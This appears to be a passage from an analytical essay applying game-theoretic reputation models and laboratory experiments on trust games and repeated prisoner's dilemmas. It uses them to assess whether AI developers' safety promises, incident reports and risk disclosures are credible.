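Kreps and Wilson show in general that if the players meet more often for proportionally smaller stakes, the number of doubtful encounters at the end stays the same, so these take up a smaller and smaller share of the total time. Milgrom and Roberts likewise find that the more often a company can use its reputation, the more that reputation is worth and the more the company will pay to keep it.

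However, an occasion counts towards the total only if the developer could gain by breaking its promise and later customers can see what it did. If a company would gain nothing by skipping its monthly safety report, publishing the report does not add twelve encounters a year.

### Patience still matters

The developer has an incentive to keep its promise only if the inequality from the second-last encounter, 60 + 150d ≥ 150 + 10d, holds. This requires d ≥ 90/140, or about 0.64, the same patience that grim trigger requires in an endless game. Doubt about motives can sustain cooperation in a game with a known end, but only if the developer is already this patient.

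If d is below 0.64, even certain trust at the next encounter is worth less than 90 today, so a normal developer would break the first promise that anyone trusted. Customers can foresee this, so they trust a developer only if they already believe the probability that it is the commitment type is at least 0.79. Extra encounters make no difference. Kreps and Wilson find the same in the chain-store game, where a chain that discounts the future heavily enough gives way to the first rival.

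With r + h = 0.3, the longest workable gap between encounters is therefore still about a year and a half. Long gaps weaken a promise with a deadline because they both reduce d and leave fewer encounters before the end.

### Two rivals who are both tempted

In the trust game only the developer can cheat, but in the prisoner's dilemma both A and B can. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that doubt about just one player's motives can be enough to make both cooperate.

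In their main model, B gives a small probability to A being a player that can only follow tit-for-tat. Such a player cooperates at the first encounter and afterwards copies whatever B did at the one before. Otherwise A is normal, and B is known to be normal. The players do not discount the future. The proof does not describe the equilibrium in full, which would be very complicated, but it limits how much defection any equilibrium can contain:

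- If A ever departs from tit-for-tat, B knows that A is normal, and backward induction makes both defect from then on.
- B can always try cooperating until A defects. At worst this costs B one encounter of cooperating alone. If A really is the tit-for-tat type, it brings the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the game, so B's expected payoff must grow with the number of encounters left.
- A normal A can copy tit-for-tat too, and its total payoff will then stay close to B's. With many encounters left, this is worth more than the single gain from a betrayal, so A imitates tit-for-tat for certain.
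- B therefore faces tit-for-tat in practice, whatever A's type. Repeated defections would cost B too much, so it can make only a limited number of them.

This limits the number of encounters at which either player defects. The limit depends on the payoffs and on B's initial doubt, but not on the length of the game, so the players must cooperate most of the time in a long enough game.

For the payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100, the ceiling is still very high. If B sees a 10% chance of facing the tit-for-tat type, the formula allows defection in up to about 480 encounters, or 120 years of quarterly meetings. At 33%, it allows about 150. Kreps and colleagues say that their bounds are loose. With one set of payoffs, even when B is virtually certain to face tit-for-tat, the bound for the best equilibria allows defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last one.

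*Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, a textbook chapter (Rasmusen 2005), gives a simpler calculation of how long a game must be for a player to start by cooperating, even if it expects the worst of a normal opponent. Suppose that A is either a type that cooperates until B defects or, more probably, a player that always defects. B can always defect, or it can cooperate until either A defects or the last encounter comes, and then defect. Compared with always defecting, the second strategy lowers B's total payoff by 110 if A always defects, and raises it by 50 for every encounter except one if A is the cooperative type. If there is a 10% chance that A is the cooperative type, the second strategy has the higher expected payoff in a game of at least 21 encounters. If the chance is 33%, six encounters are enough.

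Once B is willing to take that gamble, a normal A would be foolish to defect at once, so A cooperates too. The calculation shows why a small doubt can start cooperation, though it does not give the equilibrium.

Discounting weakens this argument. At a discount factor of 0.95, B's gamble is worthwhile only if the chance that the other player is the cooperative type is more than about 11%, however long the game lasts, because the later rewards are worth so little today. The trust game avoids this problem because each customer risks its money for an immediate return, so only the developer has to be patient.

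The kind of reputation that helps also differs between the two games. A customer wants a developer that keeps its promises unconditionally. But if B, a rival, expected A to keep its promise whatever happened, B would break its own promise every time and collect 150. A can encourage B to cooperate only if A has a reputation for reciprocity, so that B thinks A may reward cooperation and punish defection.

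Kreps and colleagues also examine a model in which each player suspects that the other might enjoy mutual cooperation too much to want to cheat a cooperator. If both players have this suspicion, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few encounters, but there are others in which long-run cooperation never starts. If only one has it, both normal players defect throughout. Two developers that suspect each other of good intentions may therefore still fail to cooperate, because each must also expect the other to start cooperating or to reciprocate.

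### When everyone knows the truth

Milgrom and Roberts show that reputation can matter even when no one is really in doubt about a player's motives. In one of their examples, a chain store faces two rivals in turn. The first rival knows that the chain is an ordinary one that loses by fighting. The chain thinks the second rival is equally likely to know this or to be unsure.

Fighting the first rival would cost the chain 0.2. If the second rival is unsure, the fight keeps it away, which is worth 1 to the chain. On average the chain gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by fighting, so it would fight. The first rival foresees this and stays out, even though it has no doubts about the chain. It stays out even when the second rival also knows the truth.

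Backward induction requires a player's motives to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Even if several competitors have each privately decided that a developer's safety promise is insincere, the developer might still keep it as long as it believes that some of them could be persuaded otherwise.

This makes reputation effects more robust than one would expect from the small probabilities. It also means that publicly exposing a company's motives could do more damage than the same information passing quietly between insiders.

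### The choice of odd type

Kreps and Wilson suspected that the outcome depends on which odd type the theorist assumes, and they warned that game theory cannot determine which type is right. Fudenberg and Maskin later proved the first point, using odd types that follow whatever pattern of play the theorist has in mind and punish any departure from it.

Suppose A and B each think there is a small chance that the other is a type that insists on a lopsided arrangement. Under this arrangement, both keep their promises at three encounters in a row, and at the fourth A breaks its promise while B keeps its own. If either departs from this pattern, the odd type defects forever. Over four encounters, A averages 82.5 and B averages 20, which is still more than the 10 B would get from permanent defection. In a long enough game without discounting, two normal developers would follow the pattern most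 of the time, because each would be afraid to reveal that it is normal.

The same amount of doubt can therefore support either full cooperation or regular breaches by one side. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how believable the odd type behind it is. It is easy to imagine a developer that always keeps its published promises, or one that keeps them while its rivals do, but hard to imagine one devoted to cheating at every fourth encounter.

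The choice is harder between those extremes. A company might be committed to its safety promises unless a rival is about to overtake it, or until its investors object, or only for dangers the public understands. Observers would draw different conclusions from the same record depending on which type they imagined. Milgrom and Roberts admit that the choice between theories may appear arbitrary when many are possible.

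The models also assume that the players begin with the same beliefs and know that they do, which Rasmusen notes is the standard starting point for such games. In the trust game, the developer needs to know the customers' belief to work out when they will stop trusting it. Suppose eight encounters remain, and some customers start with a belief of 0.33 while others start with 0.10. The first group trusts the developer and the second does not, though both are rational and have seen the same record. A developer that cannot tell which group the next customer belongs to may misjudge how much its reputation is worth.

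People who have dealt with many similar companies might form roughly the same belief. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and few of their promises have yet become hard to keep, so it is unclear what a shared belief about them would be based on.

Some other simplifications seem less important. A player in these models has only two actions, which makes imitation easy, whereas a real company can partly keep a promise. Kreps and Wilson doubted that the two-action limit was crucial to their results. They admitted that a single lapse destroys a reputation in their model, and thought this fragility was part of what made the reputation so valuable.

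### A truly single encounter

Every result so far depends on a later encounter at which the reputation will be useful. If there is none (n = 1), a normal developer is certain to break its promise, however strongly others believe it is honest, so doubt about its motives does not improve its behavior. That doubt can still make it reasonable for the customer to trust the developer, but only if the probability of the commitment type is at least 0.79.

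A decisive choice, such as handing AI research over to AI systems, might instead come at the end of a series of ordinary ones. Suppose that breaking the last promise would gain the developer 900 more than keeping it, instead of 90 more. A normal developer then has a stronger reason to behave well beforehand, because it wants customers to trust it when the larger gain is available. Customers know this, and in the example above, the chance that the last customer trusts a developer with a perfect record falls from 68% to 10%.

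In that calculation, the customer's own loss is still 100. If a breach at the decisive moment would cost the customer 1,000, the customer would need to be about 97% sure that the developer was the commitment type. A record of kept promises can provide that much confidence only if normal developers would probably have broken some of them.

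## What laboratory experiments show about building a reputation

In one of the best-known experiments on reputation, Camerer and Weigelt had subjects play the trust game with a deadline as a series of loans. The payoffs were the same, so the game's equilibrium predicts what the subjects should have done in each round.

### The lending game

A borrower met eight lenders in turn. Each lender either made a loan or refused, and a borrower who received a loan either repaid it or defaulted. Every lender could see what had happened in earlier rounds. An ordinary borrower earned 150 by defaulting, 60 by repaying and 10 if the lender refused. Other borrowers, called the commitment type, had payoffs that made repayment their best choice. Everyone knew the chance that a borrower was this type, which was 33% in three sessions and 10% in three others.

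Ordinary borrowers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, repaying early loans and defaulting more and more often as the end of the game approached. But they repaid more often, and kept repaying for longer, than the theory predicts. Lenders often behaved as predicted too, though a few lent to borrowers who had already defaulted, which the theory rules out.

Camerer and Weigelt explained the extra repayment by supposing that lenders expected some ordinary borrowers to be honest too. They called this expectation a "homemade prior" because subjects brought it with them to the laboratory. They estimated it at about 17% in both versions of the game by finding the first round with a substantial number of defaults and calculating what belief would make defaults begin there. In the 33% version, this raises the probability that a lender assigns to the borrower acting honestly to 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67,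 or about 0.44.

The table gives the equilibrium forecasts for the 33% version, with and without the homemade prior, for a borrower who has repaid every loan and never been refused one. The forecasts leave out discounting, which hardly matters within a laboratory session.

| Round | Lender lends (belief 0.33) | Ordinary borrower repays (belief 0.33) | Lender lends (belief 0.44) | Ordinary borrower repays (belief 0.44) |
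|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 64% | 65% | 100% | 85% |
| 6 | 64% | 58% | 64% | 58% |
| 7 | 64% | 44% | 64% | 44% |
| 8 | 64% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

In this version, the homemade prior is a modest correction, because it changes the forecast only in rounds 4 and 5. It matters far more when there are no honest borrowers. Camerer and Weigelt ran further sessions in which every borrower had the ordinary payoffs and lenders were not told of any other kind. Without a homemade prior, the theory predicts no lending in such a game. Subjects did lend, and a prior of about 17% again fit best.

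That striking agreement rests on little evidence. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, pointed out that the method uses data from only one round of each game. He re-estimated the prior from all eight rounds and got 7% for the 33% version, 19% for the 10% version and 20% for the version with no honest borrowers. His estimates for individual sessions ranged from 7% to 55%. The 17% figure is probably best taken as evidence that lenders expected some borrowers to be honest without being paid to be, not as a measurement of how many.

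Schmidt also checked whether the theory fit well only because it had adjustable parameters. He built a rival model in which lenders and borrowers chose at random with fixed odds, whatever had happened before. It fit the data much worse than the reputation models that included a homemade prior. Subjects were evidently responding to the borrower's record and to the number of rounds left.

### A smaller temptation

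Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, ran a similar lending game. They found much the same behaviour as Camerer and Weigelt when they used the same payoffs. They then reduced what an ordinary borrower earned by defaulting.

In the equilibrium, each side's odds of lending or repaying in the later rounds depend on the other side's payoffs. If the borrower is less tempted to default but the lender's payoffs have not changed, the borrower should repay as often as before. The lender should lend less often, because a less tempted borrower needs less reward for repaying. If defaulting paid only 100, for example, the lender would lend 40/90 of the time, or 44%, instead of 64%. These predictions differ from common sense, which suggests that a less tempted borrower will repay more often and that lenders will trust it more.

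Both predictions failed. Borrowers' behaviour changed when it should have stayed the same, and lending moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

This result damages the theory more than a poor fit would. If borrowers merely repay too often, a theorist can assume a larger homemade prior or allow for mistakes. But the size of a fixed prior affects only the round in which borrowers start to default. From then on, the theory predicts less lending when the temptation to default is lower, whatever the prior. Neral and Ochs accordingly found that a prior like Camerer and Weigelt's could not reconcile their own results with the theory.

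The theory could still hold if the prior depended on the payoffs. Schmidt estimated it at 6% with the original payoffs and 30% with the smaller temptation. It is plausible that more people resist a small temptation than a large one. But then we could infer little about the prior in one game from measuring it in another, and nobody has measured it for safety promises. The theory would also be least reliable for predicting what happens when a fine or a new rule reduces the gain from breaking a promise, which is what a policymaker would most want to use it for.

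Neral and Ochs's game had six rounds instead of eight, and the borrower faced the same lender throughout. These differences make their results hard to compare directly with the earlier ones, but they do not explain the failed prediction, because they were present both before and after the payoffs changed.

### Reputation and decency

Lenders who expected some honesty even when borrowers had nothing to gain from it may have been right. People can cooperate because they want others to trust them later, or because they like to cooperate with people who do the same, and the two motives often produce the same behavior. Experimenters try to separate the motives by comparing repeated games with single games against a series of new partners, in which a good reputation is useless.

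Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, controlled whether subjects could build reputations and varied subjects' beliefs about how likely their opponent was to be altruistic. The responses strongly supported the reputation theory. But subjects who could not build reputations also cooperated, and they kept cooperating through 200 single games. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputations in the repeated games were "well-deserved", because a significant number of people really were altruistic.

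*Cooperation without Reputation* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1996) made a similar comparison at the University of Iowa but looked at individuals as well as averages. Forty students played 20 one-round prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. Thirty others practiced with some one-round games, then played two ten-round games, keeping the same partner throughout each game. In each round, both players earned 800 points if they both cooperated and 350 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 1,000 and the cooperator got nothing. More points gave a player a better chance of winning a dollar in a lottery after each round.

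Students cooperated 22% of the time in the last ten single games, compared with 52% and 57% in the two repeated games. Cooperation in the repeated games generally declined towards the end, as the theory predicts.

The theory's detailed predictions fit the results less well. Under the theory, a selfish player never cooperates after either side has defected, and never cooperates in the last round. Only 15 of the 60 individual records met both conditions, and only 3 of the 30 pairs did. This is a strict test, because a single slip fails it. But the timing of defection also differed from the prediction. In the equilibrium that Cooper and colleagues examined, cooperation starts at almost 70% and falls below 10% by the fifth round. In the experiment, it stayed above 50% until the ninth round, and nearly a quarter of players still cooperated in the tenth.

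The theory predicts so much early defection because, with these payoffs, a selfish player cooperates in the ninth round only if it believes there is at least a 31% chance that its partner is a genuine cooperator. If players start with a lower estimate, it can reach 31% only if many selfish players have already defected. The students kept trusting partners whose records, according to the theory, were weak evidence that they were genuine cooperators.

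Cooper and colleagues' model of altruism could not account for all the cooperation that students showed in the repeated games either. They estimated that about one student in eight was an altruist, and most of these cooperated only part of the time. They modelled an altruist as someone who gets extra satisfaction from cooperating. If that satisfaction is worth more than 200 points but less than 350, the player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator and to defect against a defector. Such a player may refuse to risk cooperating in a single game but take that risk in a ten-round game, where cooperating once could lead to nine more rounds of cooperation. Repetition can therefore increase cooperation even if no selfish player is building a reputation.

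A later experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012) separated the motives more directly. As Cox, Jones and colleagues (2015) describe in *Revealed Reputations in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, players could choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case the game continued. A player who moved second and cooperated only if the game continued was presumably protecting a reputation. Between a third and two thirds of the second movers who cooperated did so only on that condition. The rest cooperated even in the last round, when it could bring them no further benefit.

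Both motives therefore seem to be common, and outsiders have difficulty telling them apart. This matters for AI developers because only one of the motives still gives them a reason to cooperate in their last encounter.

### When the record shows a selfish player

If cooperation depends on doubt about a player's motives, it should collapse once the doubt is gone. Cox and colleagues tested this by showing people their partners' past behavior.

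The subjects played prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other saw that move before responding. Each got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 12 and the cooperator got 0. Subjects played five repeated games with various partners, then five more with new ones. In one version, first movers in the last five games could see the second mover's record from the first five. Second movers had not known that anyone would see this record, so they had no reason to cooperate just to improve it.

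Cooperation increased when first movers could see how second movers had played in earlier games. First movers trusted partners with cooperative records more, but did not trust those with poor records any less. Even people who had seldom cooperated in the first five games became more willing to do so, including with partners whose records were relatively bad. This is surprising because a selfish second mover will usually have defected near the end of some earlier game. A first mover who sees this knows that the second mover does not always reciprocate, so by backward induction both should defect from the start.

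Cox and colleagues suggest that each player guesses how long the other will keep reciprocating, rather than reasoning all the way back from the last round. Each cooperates as long as the likely gains outweigh the risk that the other defects first. A record of late defections may then be reassuring, because it shows that the partner cooperates for most of the game. In their game, a player who thinks the other equally likely to start defecting in any round should cooperate until the second-last round. With ten encounters and payoffs of 150, 60, 10 and −100, A would cooperate for the first four or five encounters if it made the same guess.

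This is encouraging for agreements between rivals, who seldom think of each other as selfless. It suggests that A and B could cooperate for some time even after each concluded that the other would eventually break its word. That would not help a customer who mainly worries about the final, decisive promise.

### How experience changes the timing of defection

If people cooperate because they have not thought the game through, experience might teach them to defect earlier. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had subjects play 25 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperation ended in earlier rounds as the subjects gained experience. But Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the evidence on this question inconclusive after more than half a century of experiments. They note that Selten and Stoecker used only one set of payoffs and acknowledged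 that the decline might slow and leave cooperation at some stable level.

Embrey and colleagues analyzed past experiments and ran a new one. They found that the set-up of the repeated game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, although backward induction implies that it should have no effect. According to Cox and colleagues, an earlier draft of the study found that players learn to reciprocate up to a certain round and then defect, and that this round moves earlier only very slowly from one game to the next.

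Experience teaches people to anticipate the end of a game, but only after they have played many complete games. AI developers don't have many finished games to learn from, so their cooperation is unlikely to unravel through practice alone, though an executive can also learn to look ahead by reading game theory.

Some economists instead explain reputation through learning. Chong, Camerer and Ho, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, assume that some of the players who appear only briefly, such as the lenders, learn from what has happened so far. Some borrowers think only of the present round, while others foresee how lenders will learn, and so repay in order to "teach" them to lend. When Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, fitted a model of this kind to repeated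 trust games, it predicted behaviour better than a version of the type-based theory that allowed for errors. On this account, a customer can come to rely on a developer because doing so has worked well so far, without forming any view of the developer's motives.

### Four encounters or eight

All these games gave players more encounters than AI developers are likely to have in a year. *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) comes closest to testing rare interaction. It varied the number of encounters in a version of the chain-store game, with each defender facing either four or eight entrants in turn. An ordinary defender earned 300 if an entrant stayed out, 160 if it gave way to one that came in, and 70 if it fought. Fighting therefore cost the defender 90 immediately, and scaring off the next entrant was worth 140, the same amounts as in the lending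 game. Entrants knew that one defender in three always earned more by fighting.

The theory predicts that with eight entrants, an ordinary defender would certainly fight any of the first three who entered, so those three should expect a fight and stay out. With four entrants, the defender should sometimes give way even to the first, and about 36% of entrants should challenge a defender who has never given way.

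Play was surprisingly similar in the two games. In both, most ordinary defenders gave way to the first entrant. In the eight-entrant game, where a reputation was worth more, they were 24 percentage points less likely to fight that entrant than in the four-entrant game. More than 80% of first entrants challenged in the four-entrant game, and the rate was also very high in the eight-entrant game. After that, defenders fought more and entrants became more cautious. Many defenders kept fighting until the second-last entrant, when they had little left to protect.

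Once a defender had a reputation for fighting, it deterred challenges. Entrants who had seen a defender give way were significantly more likely to challenge that defender than entrants who had not. Defenders fought to be seen fighting rather than because they enjoyed it. When Tingley and Walter ran the game with new subjects and a single encounter, ordinary defenders fought only 8% of the time.

Increasing the number of encounters from one to four therefore made a great difference, but a further increase to eight made very little. Cox and colleagues report that Brandts and Figueras (2003) also found more cooperation in short games than the theory predicts. This is encouraging for developers who meet rarely, because reputation seems to support cooperation with fewer future encounters than the equilibrium requires.

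The slow start is a problem when encounters are few, however. Entrants generally did not begin to stay away until the third encounter, so reputation could deter them in six encounters out of eight but in only two out of four. If safety promises followed the same pattern and were tested once a quarter, reputations would not begin to restrain anyone until halfway through the first year.

Part of the slow start came from players who never looked ahead. Many ordinary defenders either gave way nearly every time or fought nearly every time. One who gave way advised future players, "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." Defenders learned to fight earlier as they repeated the series, but in the longer game about half still gave way to the first entrant the fourth time they played it.

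When people interact only a few times, it may help if the stakes rise. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, studied two-round prisoner's dilemmas and varied how a fixed total stake was split between the rounds. Players earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. A small first round lets people show their willingness to cooperate while risking little, and the larger second round gives them a reason to do so.

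If nearly everything depends on the second round, however, selfish players give up almost nothing by cooperating in the first, so they do it too. Andreoni and Samuelson's model predicts that mutual cooperation in the first round will then be followed by defection more often. A series of minor safety commitments followed by a decision about automating AI research would be an extreme case. Commitments that required steadily larger sacrifices would be a better test.

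### From students to companies

Experiments with loans, market entry and repeated prisoner's dilemmas give fairly strong evidence that people protect a reputation when later partners can see their conduct, and that those partners respond to it. They give much weaker support to the exact equilibrium predictions, which were wrong about when reputation building starts, how long it lasts and how it responds to temptation. A forecast about AI developers deserves little confidence if it depends on the exact number of encounters left, as the tables for the lending and trust games do.

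Even the general result comes mainly from students playing for small sums. Participants earned $4 to $16 in Cooper and colleagues' experiment and $18 to $30 in Tingley and Walter's. Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change the equilibrium, but real people might think harder when more is at stake, or find a large temptation harder to resist. Tingley and Walter warn that undergraduates' behaviour in a laboratory does not show what state leaders will do, and the same surely applies to chief executives.

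Companies also make decisions in groups. Cox and colleagues describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee (2014) in which teams of two played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and discussed each move in a private chat. Teams cooperated less than individuals at first, but more as they gained experience. In the chats, they tried to guess when the other team would defect so that they could defect one round earlier. They seldom considered that the other team might be planning the same thing, and they did not discuss pretending to be a more cooperative type. A team of two is very different from a board of directors, but the experiment does suggest that discussion alone does not make players reason as the theory assumes.

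Practice makes a larger difference than any of this. Camerer and Weigelt's subjects played the eight-round game roughly 70 to 100 times in a session, and the main analysis left out the first third, when they were still learning. In the version with 33% honest borrowers, Schmidt's estimates imply that about 15% of choices in that first third were mistakes, compared with 6% in the last third. AI developers and their customers will have only one series of encounters, so they may behave more like the subjects did in the excluded games.

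Subjects also knew how many rounds there would be and what each choice paid, saw exactly what their partners had done, and in most sessions knew how many honest players to expect. People who deal with AI developers know none of this precisely. The nearest laboratory equivalent is the version of the lending game in which the experimenters told lenders nothing about honest borrowers. Schmidt's estimates of the homemade prior were 19% in one session and 55% in the other, under the same rules. Two groups of customers could well disagree as much about how likely an AI developer is to be honest.

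## How reputations fade or misfire when conduct is seen imperfectly

If a developer is patient enough, customers' initial beliefs about its honesty have little effect on what a reputation can earn it. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved this for a long-lived player who meets an endless series of partners, each of whom plays only once. If the partners see any chance, however small, that the player always does what it would most like to promise, a patient enough player gets nearly the payoff it would get if they were sure of it. This holds even if the partners also suspect the player of being other unusual types, so theorists no longer have to pick the right one.

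### How long doubt can last

Suppose customers can see whether a developer kept its promise even when nobody relied on it, and the developer gets 10 whenever nobody relies on the promise. Let b, the lowest chance of a kept promise at which a customer will rely on it, again be 0.786, and let m be the probability customers initially assign to the developer being the commitment type.

Suppose a developer always keeps its promise. Each time a customer puts the chance of the developer keeping its promise below b and it does so anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief that the developer always keeps its promise by at least 1/b, or about 1.27. That belief starts at m and cannot exceed one, so this can happen at most ln(m)/ln(b) times. If m is 0.01, the maximum is 4.61/0.241, or 19 customers.

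At worst, all 19 come first. The developer then gets 10 from each of them and 60 from every customer afterwards. Its discounted average payoff is at least 10(1 − d¹⁹) + 60d¹⁹, where d is the discount factor per encounter. The table converts discount factors into calendar time, assuming as before that r + h = 0.3.

| Discount factor | Time between encounters | Time taken by 19 encounters | Guaranteed average payoff |
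|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 12 days | 8 months | 51 |
| 0.9 | 4 months | 6.7 years | 17 |

A developer that everyone trusted would average 60, and one that nobody trusted would average 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee is worth only about a seventh of that difference. This is a minimum, and the developer may do much better in some equilibria, but a company whose promises are tested three times a year can't count on that.

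The relationship may also end before the doubt is resolved. If it ends at a rate of 0.2 per year, it has about a 26% chance of lasting 6.7 years. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) makes this point about games that the players' own actions can end, as when a currency attack topples the central bank whose reputation is at stake.

The guarantee also depends on partners who do not look ahead. A rival such as B does look ahead, and it may suspect that A will keep its promises only until B starts to rely on them. Nothing A does before then can disprove this. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT game theory course, describes an extreme case that Cripps and Thomas found in 1997. Two equally patient players each get 1 if both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise, and each might be committed to that action. Even so, both earn almost nothing in some equilibria.

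### When nobody gives the developer a chance

Levine and Fudenberg note that their result needs modifying for games in which different strategies can look the same to an observer. The ordinary trust game is one of them, because later customers learn nothing when an earlier customer refuses. If m is 0.01, every customer may refuse, so the guaranteed payoff falls to 10, no matter how patient the developer is.

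A developer could overcome distrust by showing its conduct to people who do not yet depend on it. For example, it could let an independent inspector check that it is keeping a promise before any customer has to rely on that promise. This works only if breaking the promise would benefit the developer even at that stage.

### Why a false reputation wears out

If customers see only noisy reports of what a developer did, a normal developer cannot pass for a committed one forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that its customers will almost surely work out its type in the end. Their theorem has four main conditions:

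- Every report is possible whatever the developer does, so no single report proves a breach.
- Over many encounters, the frequency of each kind of report reveals how the developer has been acting.
- Customers have one best response to the committed type's behaviour.
- A normal developer facing that response in a single encounter would not behave as the committed type does.

The inspector from earlier gives a bad report 50% of the time after a breach and 10% of the time after a kept promise. Suppose customers are 99% sure that the developer is committed, and a normal developer would always cheat. One bad report lowers their belief to about 95%, and a second lowers it to just under 80%, which is still enough for the next customer to rely on the developer. Customers would stop relying on it only after a third bad report in a row.

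A developer with a very strong reputation can cheat occasionally with almost no harm to that reputation. But it will then get bad reports slightly more often than a developer committed to never cheating, and after enough encounters customers will notice. A normal developer, which cheats when it benefits from doing so, cannot solve this by resolving never to cheat. If customers believed it would never cheat, they would blame every bad report on noise, and it could then cheat safely.

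This is consistent with the guarantee for patient players, because Levine and Fudenberg measure a player's payoff from the start of the game, when a reputation is still valuable, whereas Cripps and colleagues study what eventually happens. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first 20 encounters account for 88% of the total value, so a developer can benefit greatly from a reputation that it will later lose. If customers saw its conduct perfectly, the reputation could last forever, because a single breach would destroy it.

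The theorem gives no estimate of how long the truth takes to come out, and with only a few encounters a year it could take decades. For AI developers, the more immediate problem is probably that a company with an excellent record could survive several bad reports.

Cripps and colleagues think that reputations can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about a player's type, such as a new chief executive or owner at a company. According to Wolitzky, even a small, constant chance of such a change restores a guarantee at every later date, equal to the one the player would have had at the start if m were multiplied by that chance. If the chance is 5% at each encounter, m is 0.01 and conduct is perfectly visible, there could be at most 31 doubting customers instead of 19. Changes at the top give customers a reason to keep checking, which gives the company a reason to keep behaving well.

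A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news that reaches its customers. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky 2024) discusses a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) in which a firm's past investment determines its present quality. If customers learn about quality only from breakdowns, a firm with a high reputation keeps investing because it has the most to lose from one, while a firm with a low reputation stops. If they learn only from breakthroughs, a firm with a high reputation gains little from another, so it stops investing until its reputation has fallen. News about AI safety is mostly about things going wrong, which should keep the most trusted developers careful but gives the least trusted ones little reason to improve.

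Noise can also undermine a commitment that a company chooses for itself. *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) modifies the chain-store game so that a chain with the power to bind itself chooses its commitment, and its rivals have a small chance of misreading that choice. The reputation effect then vanishes. In equilibrium, rivals already know what such a chain would choose, so they attribute any surprising signal to error. The chain therefore gains nothing by committing to fight, and does not do so. The result does not cover commitments to act at random, which might restore some of the effect. It still suggests that a developer gains little from a binding charter if outsiders are slightly unsure what the charter requires.

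### The honest mechanic

Concern for reputation can make an honest player behave worse, as *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed with a story about a car mechanic.

Each customer's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, so both get 50 from the right repair, −100 from the wrong one, and nothing if the customer goes elsewhere. A dishonest mechanic always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

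Suppose customers initially think there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement customers see doubles the odds that the mechanic is dishonest. After seven replacements in a row, the probability is 56%, and a customer would still hire the mechanic if an honest one could be expected to do the right repair. After eight, the probability is 72%, and no customer would hire the mechanic even then.

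Suppose an honest mechanic has happened to replace seven engines in a row, and the eighth car also needs a new engine. Replacing it earns the mechanic 50 but drives away every later customer. A needless tune-up costs the mechanic 100 but proves the mechanic is honest, which brings in 50 from each later customer. If the discount factor is above 0.75, the honest mechanic does the tune-up.

The eighth customer can foresee this. An honest mechanic would do a tune-up whatever the car needed, and a dishonest one would replace the engine, so this customer loses on average either way and stays away. Replacing a seventh engine would now drive everyone away, so the mechanic faces the same temptation one customer earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, so nobody ever hires the mechanic.

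This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be honest. Ely and Välimäki show that without this assumption, the honest mechanic may sometimes get work, but the mechanic's payoff still shrinks towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. Patience helps in most reputation models but causes the damage here, because only a patient mechanic would sacrifice a customer to protect future business. With r + h = 0.3, a discount factor of 0.75 corresponds to encounters just under a year apart, so AI developers interact often enough to have this problem.

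### Which disclosures could backfire

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) sets out when the problem arises. Partners must be able to walk away, and once they do, they no longer see how the player behaves. Any conduct good enough to keep them must sometimes produce a signal that looks bad, and the player must have a worse action available that makes this signal less likely. Partners must also not think it too likely that the player is committed to good conduct. In the mechanic's case, customers who saw at least a one-in-three chance that the mechanic was committed to good conduct would hire the mechanic regardless.

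A confidential risk assessment that a government requests from a developer fits these conditions well. Suppose officials suspect that some developers exaggerate every danger, perhaps to win rules that would burden their rivals. A developer that has honestly reported several dangers may then play down the next one to keep its credibility. If officials expect this and cannot check the assessments, they may stop asking for them. A public warning fits less well because officials see it even if they have stopped consulting the developer. The developer can therefore still prove that it does not exaggerate every danger by later announcing that a model is safe.

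Mandatory incident reports can hurt a careful developer's reputation when outsiders cannot see how hard it looks for problems. Even a careful developer will have some incidents, but a careless one will have more, so each report counts against the company that files it. The careful developer could file fewer reports by looking less hard, but this would leave its customers worse off. If reporting is voluntary, a careless developer can keep quiet, so a report may even be a sign of honesty.

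Test results that outsiders can repeat should not cause this problem, because a developer gains nothing by misstating what others can check. More generally, Ely and colleagues found that the problem disappears if the player can visibly do something that makes partners want to deal with it and that a bad type would not do. Giving outside evaluators free access to a model might be such an action, if careless developers would refuse to do so.

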